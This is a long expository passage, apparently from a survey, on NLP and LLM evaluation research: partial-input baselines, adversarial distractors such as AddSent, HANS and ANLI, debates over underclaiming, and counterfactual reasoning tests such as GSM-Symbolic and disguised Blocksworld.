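Bender has not softened her position. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), she says that the term does not refer to a coherent set of technologies and calls chatbots a "parlor trick". She compares them with ELIZA, a 1966 program that used simple rules to turn users' statements into questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was shocked when his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Bender says that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are more complex but "at a fundamental level" still only manipulate linguistic form. She argues that readers have to imagine the mind behind any text to make sense of it, and that with a chatbot they imagine "a mind that isn't there".

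The article discusses human ratings of model output mainly as hidden and badly paid labor. It does not address the possibility, which she and Koller acknowledged in 2020, that such signals could teach a system some meaning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the parrot metaphor more narrowly, as a warning not to infer understanding from fluent language alone. That warning is easier to defend, and it holds however capable the models become.

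Bender argues that developers extrapolate from finite benchmark test sets to general capabilities. She says such claims remain unsupported without a theory of how the system, as built, produces the expected answers better than chance. Testers may be reading reasoning into a system that models which words are likely to come next. Work like the Othello experiments has begun to explain how systems produce their answers, but so far mostly for small networks and narrow tasks.

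## Experiments that hide part of the question

Researchers can check whether a test requires the ability it is named after by hiding something that people would need to answer its questions. If a model can answer a reading question without the passage, that question doesn't require reading the passage. They call a model tested this way a partial-input baseline.

### How the method works

Natural language inference, the task on which Gururangan and colleagues got their 67%, uses pairs of sentences called the premise and the hypothesis. Researchers label each pair "entailment" (the hypothesis follows from the premise), "contradiction" or "neutral". A researcher deletes the premises, trains a classifier on the hypotheses and labels, and scores it on hypotheses it has not seen. If it clearly beats the score for always giving the most common label, the hypotheses contain clues to the answers.

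Here is an invented dataset of 900 pairs, with 300 for each label:

| Label | Hypothesis has a negative word | Hypothesis gives a purpose | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Entailment | 15 | 30 | 255 |
| Neutral | 15 | 150 | 135 |

Always giving the same label scores 33%. A classifier that answers "contradiction" when the hypothesis contains a negative word and "entailment" otherwise gets 120 + 285 = 405 right, or 45%. If it also answers "neutral" whenever the hypothesis gives a purpose, it gets 120 + 150 + 255 = 525 right, or 58%. It does this without using the premise, and neither of its clues is perfect. A negative word, for instance, marks a contradiction in 120 of 150 cases.

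### Where the clues come from

In the real dataset, many clues came from how people wrote the hypotheses. To build SNLI, the Stanford dataset behind the 67% figure, online workers read a photograph's caption and wrote one sentence for each label. Gururangan and colleagues identified several habits that probably saved the workers time. For entailment, the workers made the caption vaguer, changing a dog to an "animal", or deleted words. For neutral sentences, they added a plausible purpose. For contradictions, besides using the negative words, they wrote that somebody was sleeping, which conflicts with almost any activity. Mentions of cats were also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many photographs showed dogs.

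The instructions may have encouraged some of this. For a sentence about two dogs in a field, the sample entailment answer mentioned "animals outdoors", and the sample neutral answer had puppies running "to catch a stick".

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues tried the method on ten datasets. On six of them, their classifier did better than always guessing the most common label. The margin was widest on SNLI, where it scored 69% against 34%. Workers' habits can't be the only cause, because the classifier also did well on a dataset that a program had generated from older annotations. It scored 86.6% there without the premises, while the best published system scored 80.6% with them.

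Replacing the workers with language models doesn't solve the problem either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar clues in hypotheses that language models wrote. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, so the models may produce similar patterns. Deleting the easy examples can also create new clues. If a researcher removes every contradiction containing "no", the word becomes a sign that the answer is one of the other two labels.

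### Reading tests without the reading

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, examined five reading tests. They made the question useless by pairing passages with random questions, or made the passage useless by scrambling it, and then trained models on the altered data. The table gives some of the models' scores in percent. The rows come from three different models, so the useful comparison is within each row.

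| Test | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, missing prepositions | 55.2 | 56.9 | 30.1 |
| Children's Book Test, missing names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Who-did-What (news stories) | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN (news stories) | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD (F1) | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

The Children's Book Test gives 20 sentences of a story and asks for a word missing from the next one. When the missing word was a preposition, a model did slightly better without those 20 sentences. On one set of computer-generated puzzles from the bAbI test, a model scored 91% from the question alone and 93% when it also had the accompanying text.

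SQuAD, the test behind the headlines of January 2018, held up well in these experiments. Kaushik and Lipton called it unusually carefully designed. It held up partly because of its format, since a model can hardly pick an answer out of a passage that is mostly random words. Skeptics of SQuAD scores therefore need other evidence, such as how models perform when researchers add misleading sentences.

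### BERT and the word "not"

In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019), Niven and Kao also repaired the test and ran the model again. Each question gives a claim and a reason, and asks which of two assumptions connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. The test's designers had concluded in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) that the test "cannot be solved by simply looking at the occurring words or phrases".

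BERT's best run scored 77%, while people without training averaged 80%. Niven and Kao were suspicious, because the questions depend on knowledge of the world that the test doesn't supply. They found that the word "not" appeared in only one of the two assumptions in 64% of questions, and that choosing that assumption was right 61% of the time. Someone who always chose it and guessed on the other questions would score about 57% (0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5). BERT also used other clues, since it reached 71% when trained on the assumptions alone, without the claim or reason.

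Niven and Kao then added a copy of every question with the claim reversed, which also reversed the right answer. Each assumption was now right once and wrong once, so its wording alone no longer helped identify the answer. BERT's best score fell to 53% and its average to 50%, which is chance. They concluded that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension".

This is strong evidence that the 77% did not reflect an understanding of arguments. It is weaker evidence about what BERT could have learned, because BERT trained on only 1,210 examples, and the clues in them offered an easier way to score. When Niven and Kao also trained it on reversed examples, it beat chance, though they attributed this to other patterns in the wording. They also claimed that clues explained all of the 77%, by adding up small gains between best runs. Typical runs fit that account less well, since BERT's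 median score fell from 67.5% with the assumptions alone to 57.4% when it also saw the reason.

### Multiple choice without the question

A large language model can take a test without training on it, so researchers can leave the question out of the prompt. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models only the answer options from three popular tests. In 11 of 12 cases, the models clearly beat a baseline that always picks the most common answer. Llama 2, a Meta model, reached 58.5% on HellaSwag, a commonsense test with four options. HellaSwag was the only one of the three tests in which people wrote the right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have helped. The models did little or no better than the baseline on prompts they could answer only from memory, so contamination was not the main explanation.

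Scores rise further if a model can first learn the patterns in a test's options. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on options alone. It scored 39% on MMLU, a test of mostly academic knowledge where chance is 25%, and 41% on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. GPT-4 Turbo had written the extra wrong options for MMLU-Pro. On GoldenSwag, a subset of HellaSwag chosen partly to fix this kind of problem, the small model scored 93%, up from 87% on the original. Chandak and colleagues recommend having models write their own answers without seeing options, and using another model to compare these with the correct answer.

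In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) repeated the options-only experiment on 12 newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. All of them scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions unrelated to Chollet's puzzles of the same name.

Many of these models write out their reasoning, which gives some idea of how they reached their answers. One picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Others tried to infer the missing question. In ARC attempts of this kind, the model's guess matched the real question 83% of the time when its answer was right and 9% when its answer was wrong. The reasoning samples passed three standard checks, but written reasoning may still not show how a model reached its answer. If it does, some of the success came from the scientific knowledge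 that the test is meant to measure.

### Image questions without the image

*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) found the same problem in tests of whether models understand pictures. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, Google's Gemini Pro scored 42.9% without the images, while random guessing scored 22.1%. The version that could see images scored only 44.4% with them. Some questions, such as "What is the capital of Nebraska?", needed no picture. Images mattered much more on other tests, such as MMBench, where OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 17.6% without them and 69.6% with them.

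To address this problem, the paper introduced MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions. The researchers took candidate questions from existing tests, removed any that more than two of eight text-only models could answer, and checked the rest by hand.

A model can do well on a visual test without seeing the images because it knows a lot or because the questions and answers follow patterns. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set" to Expose Exploitable Non-Visual Shortcuts* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) separated these explanations by training a text-only model on most of a test's questions and answers and scoring it on the rest. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos, this training raised the score by 17.9 points. More than half the answers to its counting questions are "2". On MMMU the training hardly helped, yet GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions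 without the image, so its success without images came mostly from what it already knew.

Leading models of late 2025 did no worse at this. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six image and video tests. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. This ratio makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because it includes lucky guesses. A model that scores 80% on four-option questions would still keep 31% of its accuracy by guessing at random without the images. A second result doesn't have this weakness. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the practice questions for a chest X-ray test. Without seeing any X-rays, it beat every leading model they compared it with, and the average radiologist, on new questions.

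They also found that models often described the missing image in detail as if it were there. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 there was no image and asked it to guess, it scored lower. Test designers who look for flawed questions by asking a model to guess may therefore miss some.

Better benchmark design can largely prevent models from answering questions without the image. On the benchmark in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), open models answered 40% to 69% of the basic questions with the image and only 5% to 9% without it. But the older tests remain in use. *MMGist* (2026) reports that five smaller current models averaged 51.2% on MMMU from the text alone.

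### Can ignore, or does ignore?

All these experiments show that a model can answer some of a test's questions correctly without the ability the test is supposed to measure. They don't show how the same model does when it has the whole question. A student who can guess the answers to a reading exam from the options may still be able to read. *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* (2023) notes that many questions in real language exams for people can also be answered without the ability being tested.

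Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) titled their reply *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They took examples that a model could get right from one sentence alone and rewrote the rest so that the answer changed. One hypothesis was that a girl was riding her ox in a desert. She was in a green field in the original premise and in the Sahara in the new one. A model relying on the hypothesis alone would still give the old answer. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, was right 75% to 90% of the time on seven of the eight kinds of edit, but only 42% of the time on the eighth, where a neutral hypothesis became an entailment. Srikanth and Rudinger call partial-input results "agnostic warning signs".

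Gururangan and colleagues argued that models relied heavily on artifacts, but their results also give the defenders some support. The best model they tested scored 93.4% on the SNLI examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong. The drop is large, but 72.7% is far above chance, so the model must have been using more than the simple clues that had failed on those examples.

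In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) built 820 multiple-choice questions in pairs. The questions in each pair had the same two options but different right answers, so the options alone couldn't reveal the answer. The ranking of 12 models hardly changed. This suggests that no model owed its high rank to shortcuts, but the ranking would also stay the same if all the models relied on shortcuts equally.

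A larger study, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), found that models given the full question may still rely on such clues, depending on the task and the data. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) give an example with images in *Seeing without Looking*. Small open models fell to about chance on three tests when the image was missing, so they were using it. But when the researchers replaced the object they were asked about, six models still answered that the original object was there 27% to 63% of the time.

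*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) points out that a low partial-input score doesn't prove a test is free of exploitable patterns either, because some patterns show up only in the full question. In one of its examples, the answer is "contradiction" whenever the premise mentions a camera and the hypothesis says that a boy is crying, so a model that sees only one of the sentences can't use the pattern.

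The claim that popular tests contain artifacts has held up. Researchers have kept finding them since 2018, including in tests built to avoid them. Niven and Kao's claim that BERT's 77% did not show an understanding of arguments has also held up as a claim about BERT. Gururangan and colleagues' prediction that models will exploit shortcuts wherever they exist remains open, because models given the full question sometimes exploit them and sometimes don't. Partial-input scores can't settle the question. As *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) explains, these scores show that a clue exists, and researchers usually check whether a model uses it by testing the model on new examples where the clue no longer works.

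## Experiments that add misleading text or break word patterns

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) suspected that reading systems answered SQuAD questions mostly by looking for text that shared words with the question. They added a sentence to each paragraph that shared many of the question's words but didn't answer it, so that a system using this shortcut would give a wrong answer. Added text that misleads a model but should not change the answer is called an adversarial distractor.

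### Building the misleading sentence

Suppose a paragraph explains that Clara Holt designed a town's northern station in 1881, and the question is "Who designed the northern station in 1881?" Jia and Liang's method, AddSent, has four steps:

1. A program changes the question's meaning by replacing nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. The result might be "Who designed the southern station in 1882?"
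2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, from a list that covers 26 types. For a person, the fake answer is "Jeff Dean".
3. About 50 grammar rules turn the new question and the fake answer into a statement: "Jeff Dean designed the southern station in 1882."
4. Five online workers each correct the statement's grammar. Three others throw out any version that is still ungrammatical or that conflicts with the real answer.

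The program adds each surviving sentence in turn to the end of the paragraph and keeps the one that produces the model's worst answer. Clara Holt still designed the northern station, so the right answer stays the same.

Jia and Liang added a distracting sentence to the passages for 1,000 SQuAD questions, and the average F1 of sixteen published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. They had used only four of the models while developing the method, but it also lowered the scores of the other twelve. When the added sentence made one of those four models change a right answer to a wrong one, the wrong answer came from that sentence 96.6% of the time. A cruder attack added ten words of gibberish, chosen by trial and error against each model, and reduced the four models' average F1 from 75.7 to 6.7.

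People also did worse with AddSent, falling from 92.6 to 79.5. Much of that drop comes from keeping only the worst result from up to five versions, which gives people more chances to make a mistake. Adding one random distractor to each paragraph is a fairer comparison. People then lost 3.4 points, while the sixteen models' average fell by about 29 points to 46.6.

Training one model on distractors raised its F1 on AddSent from 34.8 to 70.4. But when Jia and Liang moved the distractor to the start of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and avoid answers like "Jeff Dean".

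### Questions without an answer

Jia and Liang then joined one of SQuAD's creators to repair the test. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) attributes part of the problem to the guarantee that every answer is in the paragraph, which lets a model pick the phrase that seems most related to the question without checking that the text supports it. The researchers paid workers to write 53,775 questions that the paragraphs don't answer, each with a tempting wrong answer in the paragraph. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 whaling treaty without naming it, and also mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. When asked for the name of the 1937 treaty, a model should decline to answer rather than name the 1940 act.

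The best model tested scored 66.3 F1 on the new version, SQuAD 2.0, and 85.8 on the old one. On SQuAD 2.0, people scored 89.5, and a system that declined to answer every question would score 48.9.

The gap lasted about nine months. Stanford University's leaderboard lists a model from March 20, 2019 with an F1 of 89.474, just above the human score of 89.452. The model, which the Chinese AI company iFLYTEK and the Harbin Institute of Technology built on BERT, also beat people on exact match. The human score was harder to beat than the original SQuAD's because it came from a majority vote among several people. However, a researcher on the team said in Synced's *iFLYTEK & HIT Reading Comprehension Model Betters Humans, Tops SQuAD2.0 Leaderboard* (2019) that the model was less accurate on unanswerable questions than on the others. By June 2021 the top score was 93.2.

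### Three rules about overlapping words

A similar shortcut exists in natural language inference. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models answered "entailment" whenever the premise contained all the words of the hypothesis. This rule usually works on MNLI, a dataset similar to SNLI that covers more kinds of text. The researchers counted 2,158 training examples that support it and only 261 that contradict it.

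They built HANS, a challenge set, or test designed so that a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. Its 30,000 sentence pairs target three versions of the rule. Each version works on half of its pairs and fails on the other half, where guessing would score 50%. The table gives BERT's accuracy, with invented examples of pairs where the rule fails.

| Rule: the premise entails... | Premise → hypothesis that doesn't follow | BERT where the rule works | BERT where it fails |
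|---|---|---|---|
| anything made from its words | The nurse thanked the pilot. → The pilot thanked the nurse. | 95% | 16% |
| any unbroken run of its words | The teacher near the dancer sneezed. → The dancer sneezed. | 99% | 4% |
| any complete phrase or clause in it | If the clerk left, the driver slept. → The clerk left. | 98% | 16% |

BERT had scored 84% on MNLI but scored 0% on pairs that only swapped the subject and object, like the first one in the table. HANS was also harder than MNLI for people. Online workers averaged 76%, though three linguists averaged 97%. But the workers did about equally well whether or not the hypothesis followed, so they probably weren't using the rules.

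McCoy and colleagues blamed the training data more than the models' design. Earlier work had found that BERT could tell subjects from objects, so it probably had the information it needed but hadn't learned to use it for this task. When the team added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT got almost all of HANS right. When they left some sentence types out of the extra training, the improvement did not always carry over, and BERT's accuracy on those types ranged from 0% to 100%.

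Two other methods made such checks easier to apply to many tests. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) proposed making small changes to an existing test question and checking whether a model gets every version right. Experts wrote these contrast sets for ten existing tests, and models did up to 25% worse on them than on the originals. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, which helps people write many small tests of particular language skills. In a trial, practitioners who used it found almost three times as many bugs as those who didn't.

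### Larger models and rare exceptions

Larger models soon did better on HANS, even without HANS-like training data. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) reported an overall accuracy of 77.1% for the larger version of RoBERTa. BERT had earlier scored 53.8%, which rose to 62.5% when they trained it for longer.

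Tu and colleagues traced the improvement to a few exceptions in MNLI. By their count, 727 of about 393,000 training pairs broke the word-overlap rule. Pretraining on large amounts of ordinary text made models better at learning from these exceptions, but most still relied on the shortcut when there were too few of them. When the researchers removed enough of the pairs that had high overlap but were not entailments, most of the models fell to about chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs did not hurt their performance.

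Progress was also uneven. Another challenge set contains pairs of questions that use the same words in a different order, such as "Do cats chase dogs?" and "Do dogs chase cats?" On pairs like these, the larger RoBERTa scored 39.5%, no better than a BERT model without pretraining.

BERT still fails as it did in 2019. In *UNMASK* (2026), a BERT model with ordinary training scored 84.6% on MNLI and 52.4% on HANS. On HANS pairs where the first rule in the table fails, it averaged 9.5%, though this varied a lot between training runs. This replicates the 2019 result, but because it tests the same model, it doesn't show whether later models have the problem.

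### Tests written to fool a model

The makers of a challenge set have to guess which shortcut a model uses. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Nie, Williams and colleagues had people look for weaknesses instead. A worker received a passage and a label, wrote a hypothesis to match, and immediately learned whether it had fooled a model. Other people then checked the hypotheses that had. One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name, which follows from the passage, but the model answered "neutral".

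Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model on the collected examples and repeated the process, for three rounds in all. The share of hypotheses that fooled the model and passed the check fell from 18% in the first round to about 9% in the third. The resulting test, ANLI, contains only examples that the model in their round got wrong. A RoBERTa model trained on data from all three rounds scored 73.8% on the first round's test and 44.4% on the third's, where guessing would score 33%.

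Nie and colleagues hoped that further rounds would keep the benchmark difficult as models improved, whereas a fixed benchmark quickly saturates. *Dynabench* (2021) introduced a web platform where people write examples meant to fool the best current models, over several rounds.

ANLI has stayed hard for much longer than SQuAD 2.0 did. In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight large language models without training them for the task, as reported in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026). The reasoning model Grok 4.7 averaged 77.9% on a subset of the questions, Qwen3.8-27B scored 75.2% and GPT-4o scored 71.4%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with its reasoning switched off, scored 57.7%, only slightly better than the 56.1% scored by an older RoBERTa model that had trained on ANLI. The eight did not include the latest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the best current score may well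 be higher.

Even a perfect model might not score 100% on these tests. Bowman points out that people often disagree about labels for good reasons, and that a test built from a model's "errors" will include these disputed cases. In principle, a careful person could score zero on such a test. He therefore calls absolute scores on these tests meaningless as measures of ability, but leaves aside whether they are useful for comparing models. A related problem may affect MNLI scores. Grok 4.7 scored 71.8% on MNLI, while a small RoBERTa model trained on it scored 87.8%, probably in part because training teaches a model how that dataset's annotators used the labels.

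Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also tested new models for the old shortcuts by deleting every noun. The seven models that answered without reasoning first kept 36% to 70% of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Memorized MNLI questions could have produced this difference, so the researchers collected 368 new sentence pairs that no model could have seen. All eight models still lost less accuracy on pairs written in MNLI's style than on pairs written to avoid its usual clues. Current models can therefore still use such clues when the nouns are missing, but as with the partial-input experiments, this doesn't show that they rely on them when they have the whole sentence.

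### Citing old failures as current ones

Bowman's first example of underclaiming is what happened to Jia and Liang's result. He has no quarrel with the experiment, but objects that researchers kept citing it as a fact about current systems after much better ones had appeared. His comparison uses F1 scores:

| Model | Year | SQuAD | With AddSent distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 |
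| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 |

ReasoNet had the highest ordinary SQuAD score of the sixteen models that Jia and Liang tested. Adding misleading text lowered ReasoNet's score by 42 points, but lowered XLNet's by only 20.

Bowman proposes that anyone reporting a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether much better ones exist, and whether the test was set up to trick it. He doesn't ask for the same care with successes, because developers are likely to repeat those tests on each new generation of models, but not the tests that showed failures. He also worries that understating what models can do will leave society unprepared for the effects of more capable systems.

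Bowman's charge mostly holds up for citations of Jia and Liang. His main example is a 2020 paper in which Tal Linzen cites them to support a statement about "current deep learning systems", although all sixteen models they tested predate BERT. Linzen had also co-written the HANS paper, which was better evidence because it tested BERT. The 2019 review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* calls all sixteen models state of the art, but BERT had beaten them on SQuAD almost a year earlier, and one was a simple baseline from 2016 with an F1 of about 50.

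*Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, 2026) still cites Jia and Liang for the claim that "recent studies" have shown that transformers, the type of network behind BERT and today's language models, remain vulnerable to adversarial examples. Jia and Liang tested no transformers. By contrast, Rajpurkar and colleagues cited the result fairly in 2018, when it was recent, and noted that models trained on similar distractors were harder to fool. Bowman himself cites it in his introduction as evidence that "widely-used models are surprisingly brittle", and explains only later which models these were. These few papers aren't a random sample, but they show how easily a result can be cited without making its age clear.

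Some of the weakness that Jia and Liang found persisted in ELECTRA-base, a transformer from 2020. When Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh ran AddSent on it, its exact match score fell from 85.5 to 68.9. Bowman had argued in 2021 that there was no reason to expect then-current systems to fail in similar ways, though he admitted that he knew of no results for them on this test. ELECTRA-base was not the strongest model of its time, but the drop in its score suggests that his inference was too optimistic.

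Bowman also objects to the stochastic parrots paper's use of tests from which researchers had removed accidental cues. The researchers did this by using models to filter out examples, which can distort absolute scores by an arbitrary amount, whatever skill the test is meant to measure.

Jia and Liang, and McCoy and colleagues, were right that the systems they tested relied heavily on matching words. Neither paper predicted that later systems would fail too, and McCoy and colleagues showed that better training data could largely fix the problem on HANS. That prediction came mostly from people who cited these results as limits of deep learning in general, and later systems have not done as badly. It is unclear whether the weakness has disappeared, because there seem to be no published scores on HANS or adversarial SQuAD for the leading models of 2025 and 2026. More recent evidence comes from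 adding irrelevant sentences to arithmetic problems.

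## Reworded and altered reasoning problems for large language models

Researchers can also test a language model by changing a problem without changing the reasoning it requires. They swap the names or numbers, add an irrelevant fact, disguise the objects, or alter a convention such as counting in base ten, and then compare scores on the two versions. A model that has learned the general method should do about equally well on both. A large drop suggests that the model relied partly on having seen similar problems, unless the altered version is harder for some other reason.

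### Five smaller kiwis

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) applied this method to GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 grade-school math problems. They turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times. The 25 models they tested generally did worse on the new questions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. For some models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, the drop was negligible.

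Adding irrelevant facts lowered accuracy much more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. On such problems, accuracy fell by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. It also fell significantly for o1-preview, an early reasoning model trained to write out long intermediate working before it answers. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same question, without the irrelevant fact, helped only some of them. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that current language models could not reason logically and were instead copying steps from their training data.

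*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reran the basic version of the test on 20 of the original models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new questions also contained larger numbers than the old ones, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep them similar. For five of the eight models, the change was no longer significant under any of four other prompt formats, two of which asked for a short Python program. So part of the reported drop probably came from harder arithmetic and the wording of the prompt.

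This weakens the original conclusion but doesn't show that the other 12 models were unaffected, since a test based on 100 original problems can miss small drops. Długosz and colleagues also left out OpenAI's models and the questions with irrelevant facts. The kiwi result therefore stands as a finding about the models of 2024, and it remains unclear whether current models make the same mistake. (Mirzadeh and colleagues also suspected contamination, which newly written tests such as GSM1k can detect more directly.)

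### Addition in base 9

A year earlier, *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) had changed the rules of 11 tasks. One was two-digit addition in base 9, where each column carries at nine instead of ten, so 27 + 62 is 100 rather than 89. The table gives some of GPT-4's percentage scores when the researchers asked it to think step by step.

| Task | Altered rule | Usual version | Altered version |
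|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 |
| Working out what a Python program does | List positions start at 1, not 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8 | 53.6 |
| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 |

Guessing would score 50% on the chess task, so GPT-4 did barely better than chance with the new starting position.

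A model might fail such a test because it misunderstood the new rule. To check for this, Wu and colleagues asked simpler questions, such as which number comes next in base 9, and GPT-4 got 90% of these right. It also added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, suggesting that familiarity mattered.

GPT-4 improved quickly when given worked examples, though. With 16 of them, it scored 88.4% in base 9 and 99.9% in base 8. Wu and colleagues doubted that more examples would close the remaining gap, but they did not conclude that GPT-4 relied only on memorization. Models that did well on the usual version of a task tended to do well on the altered one, and the researchers thought reasoning and memorization could coexist. They did not test people, and acknowledged that people might also do worse under unfamiliar rules if they had little time.

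*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) notes that base-9 addition only requires applying a new rule, while many what-if questions also require working backward from an outcome to a hidden fact. On math problems adapted from GSM8K, GPT-4o scored 93.1% when it only had to apply a change and 68.6% when it first had to infer a hidden fact. Open-ended what-if questions remain difficult for newer models. GPT-5.5 had the best score in *The Illusion of What If* (2026), at 64.62. Those questions require tracing consequences through many interacting causes, so the test is not a repeat of the base-9 experiment.

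### Ciphers and unlikely sentences

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted where models would fail before testing them. McCoy had earlier helped create HANS, the test of word-overlap shortcuts. Because language models learn to predict the next word of internet text, the researchers expected them to do better on common tasks and when the right answer is a likely piece of text. The team expected this even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant, such as decoding a cipher.

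A cipher that shifts every letter by 13 places in the alphabet is over 100 times more common online than one that shifts them by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from the 13-place cipher, but it decoded the 12-place version as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

GPT-4 also did better when the correct answer was likely text. It decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. When reversing a list of words, it was 97% accurate for likely results and 53% for unlikely ones. These results are strong because the researchers worked from a theory of the models' training instead of searching for embarrassing mistakes. But they chose tasks on which they expected errors, so the scores are a poor guide to how often GPT-4 failed in ordinary use.

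OpenAI's o1 reduced the problem with rare tasks more than the problem with unlikely answers. In McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, o1-preview did about as well on rare tasks as on common ones. It made acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%. The difference returned when the tasks got harder, for example when every word in a list to be sorted started with "i". The model still did worse when the answer was unlikely, with accuracy on the cipher ranging from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. It also tended to write more working for unlikely answers, so they were harder for it even when it got them right.

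### Stacking blocks under other names

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tested language models' planning with Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks one block at a time. According to *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-3 did poorly even though the problems had at most five blocks and most needed no more than eight steps. *PlanBench* (2022), a larger benchmark that the group later ran on GPT-4, concluded that language models were "pretty ineffective in reasoning about actions and change".

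The group also disguised the puzzle by replacing its vocabulary but keeping all its rules. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) uses a similar disguise, changing "on" to "pred7" and "stack" to "act3". Renaming makes no difference to a conventional planning program, which doesn't use the words' meanings. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), o1 solved about 41% of 600 disguised problems, and 37% when the new names were random. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all of them in about a quarter of a second each.

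Some models now solve almost all of these problems. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% on four PlanBench sets, including the disguised Blocksworld, without a planner. GPT-5.4 did much worse without a planner than with one, so the improvement is uneven.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used much harder problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, then replaced all the names with random strings. The models could not run code. The table gives the number of problems solved.

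| System | Normal names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

Disguising the names in the puzzles reduced GPT-4.1's score to zero but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by only 6%. Gemini's written working showed that it often recognized the disguised puzzles in four domains but never in the other four, where it lost only seven problems in total. Recognition therefore can't explain most of its success.

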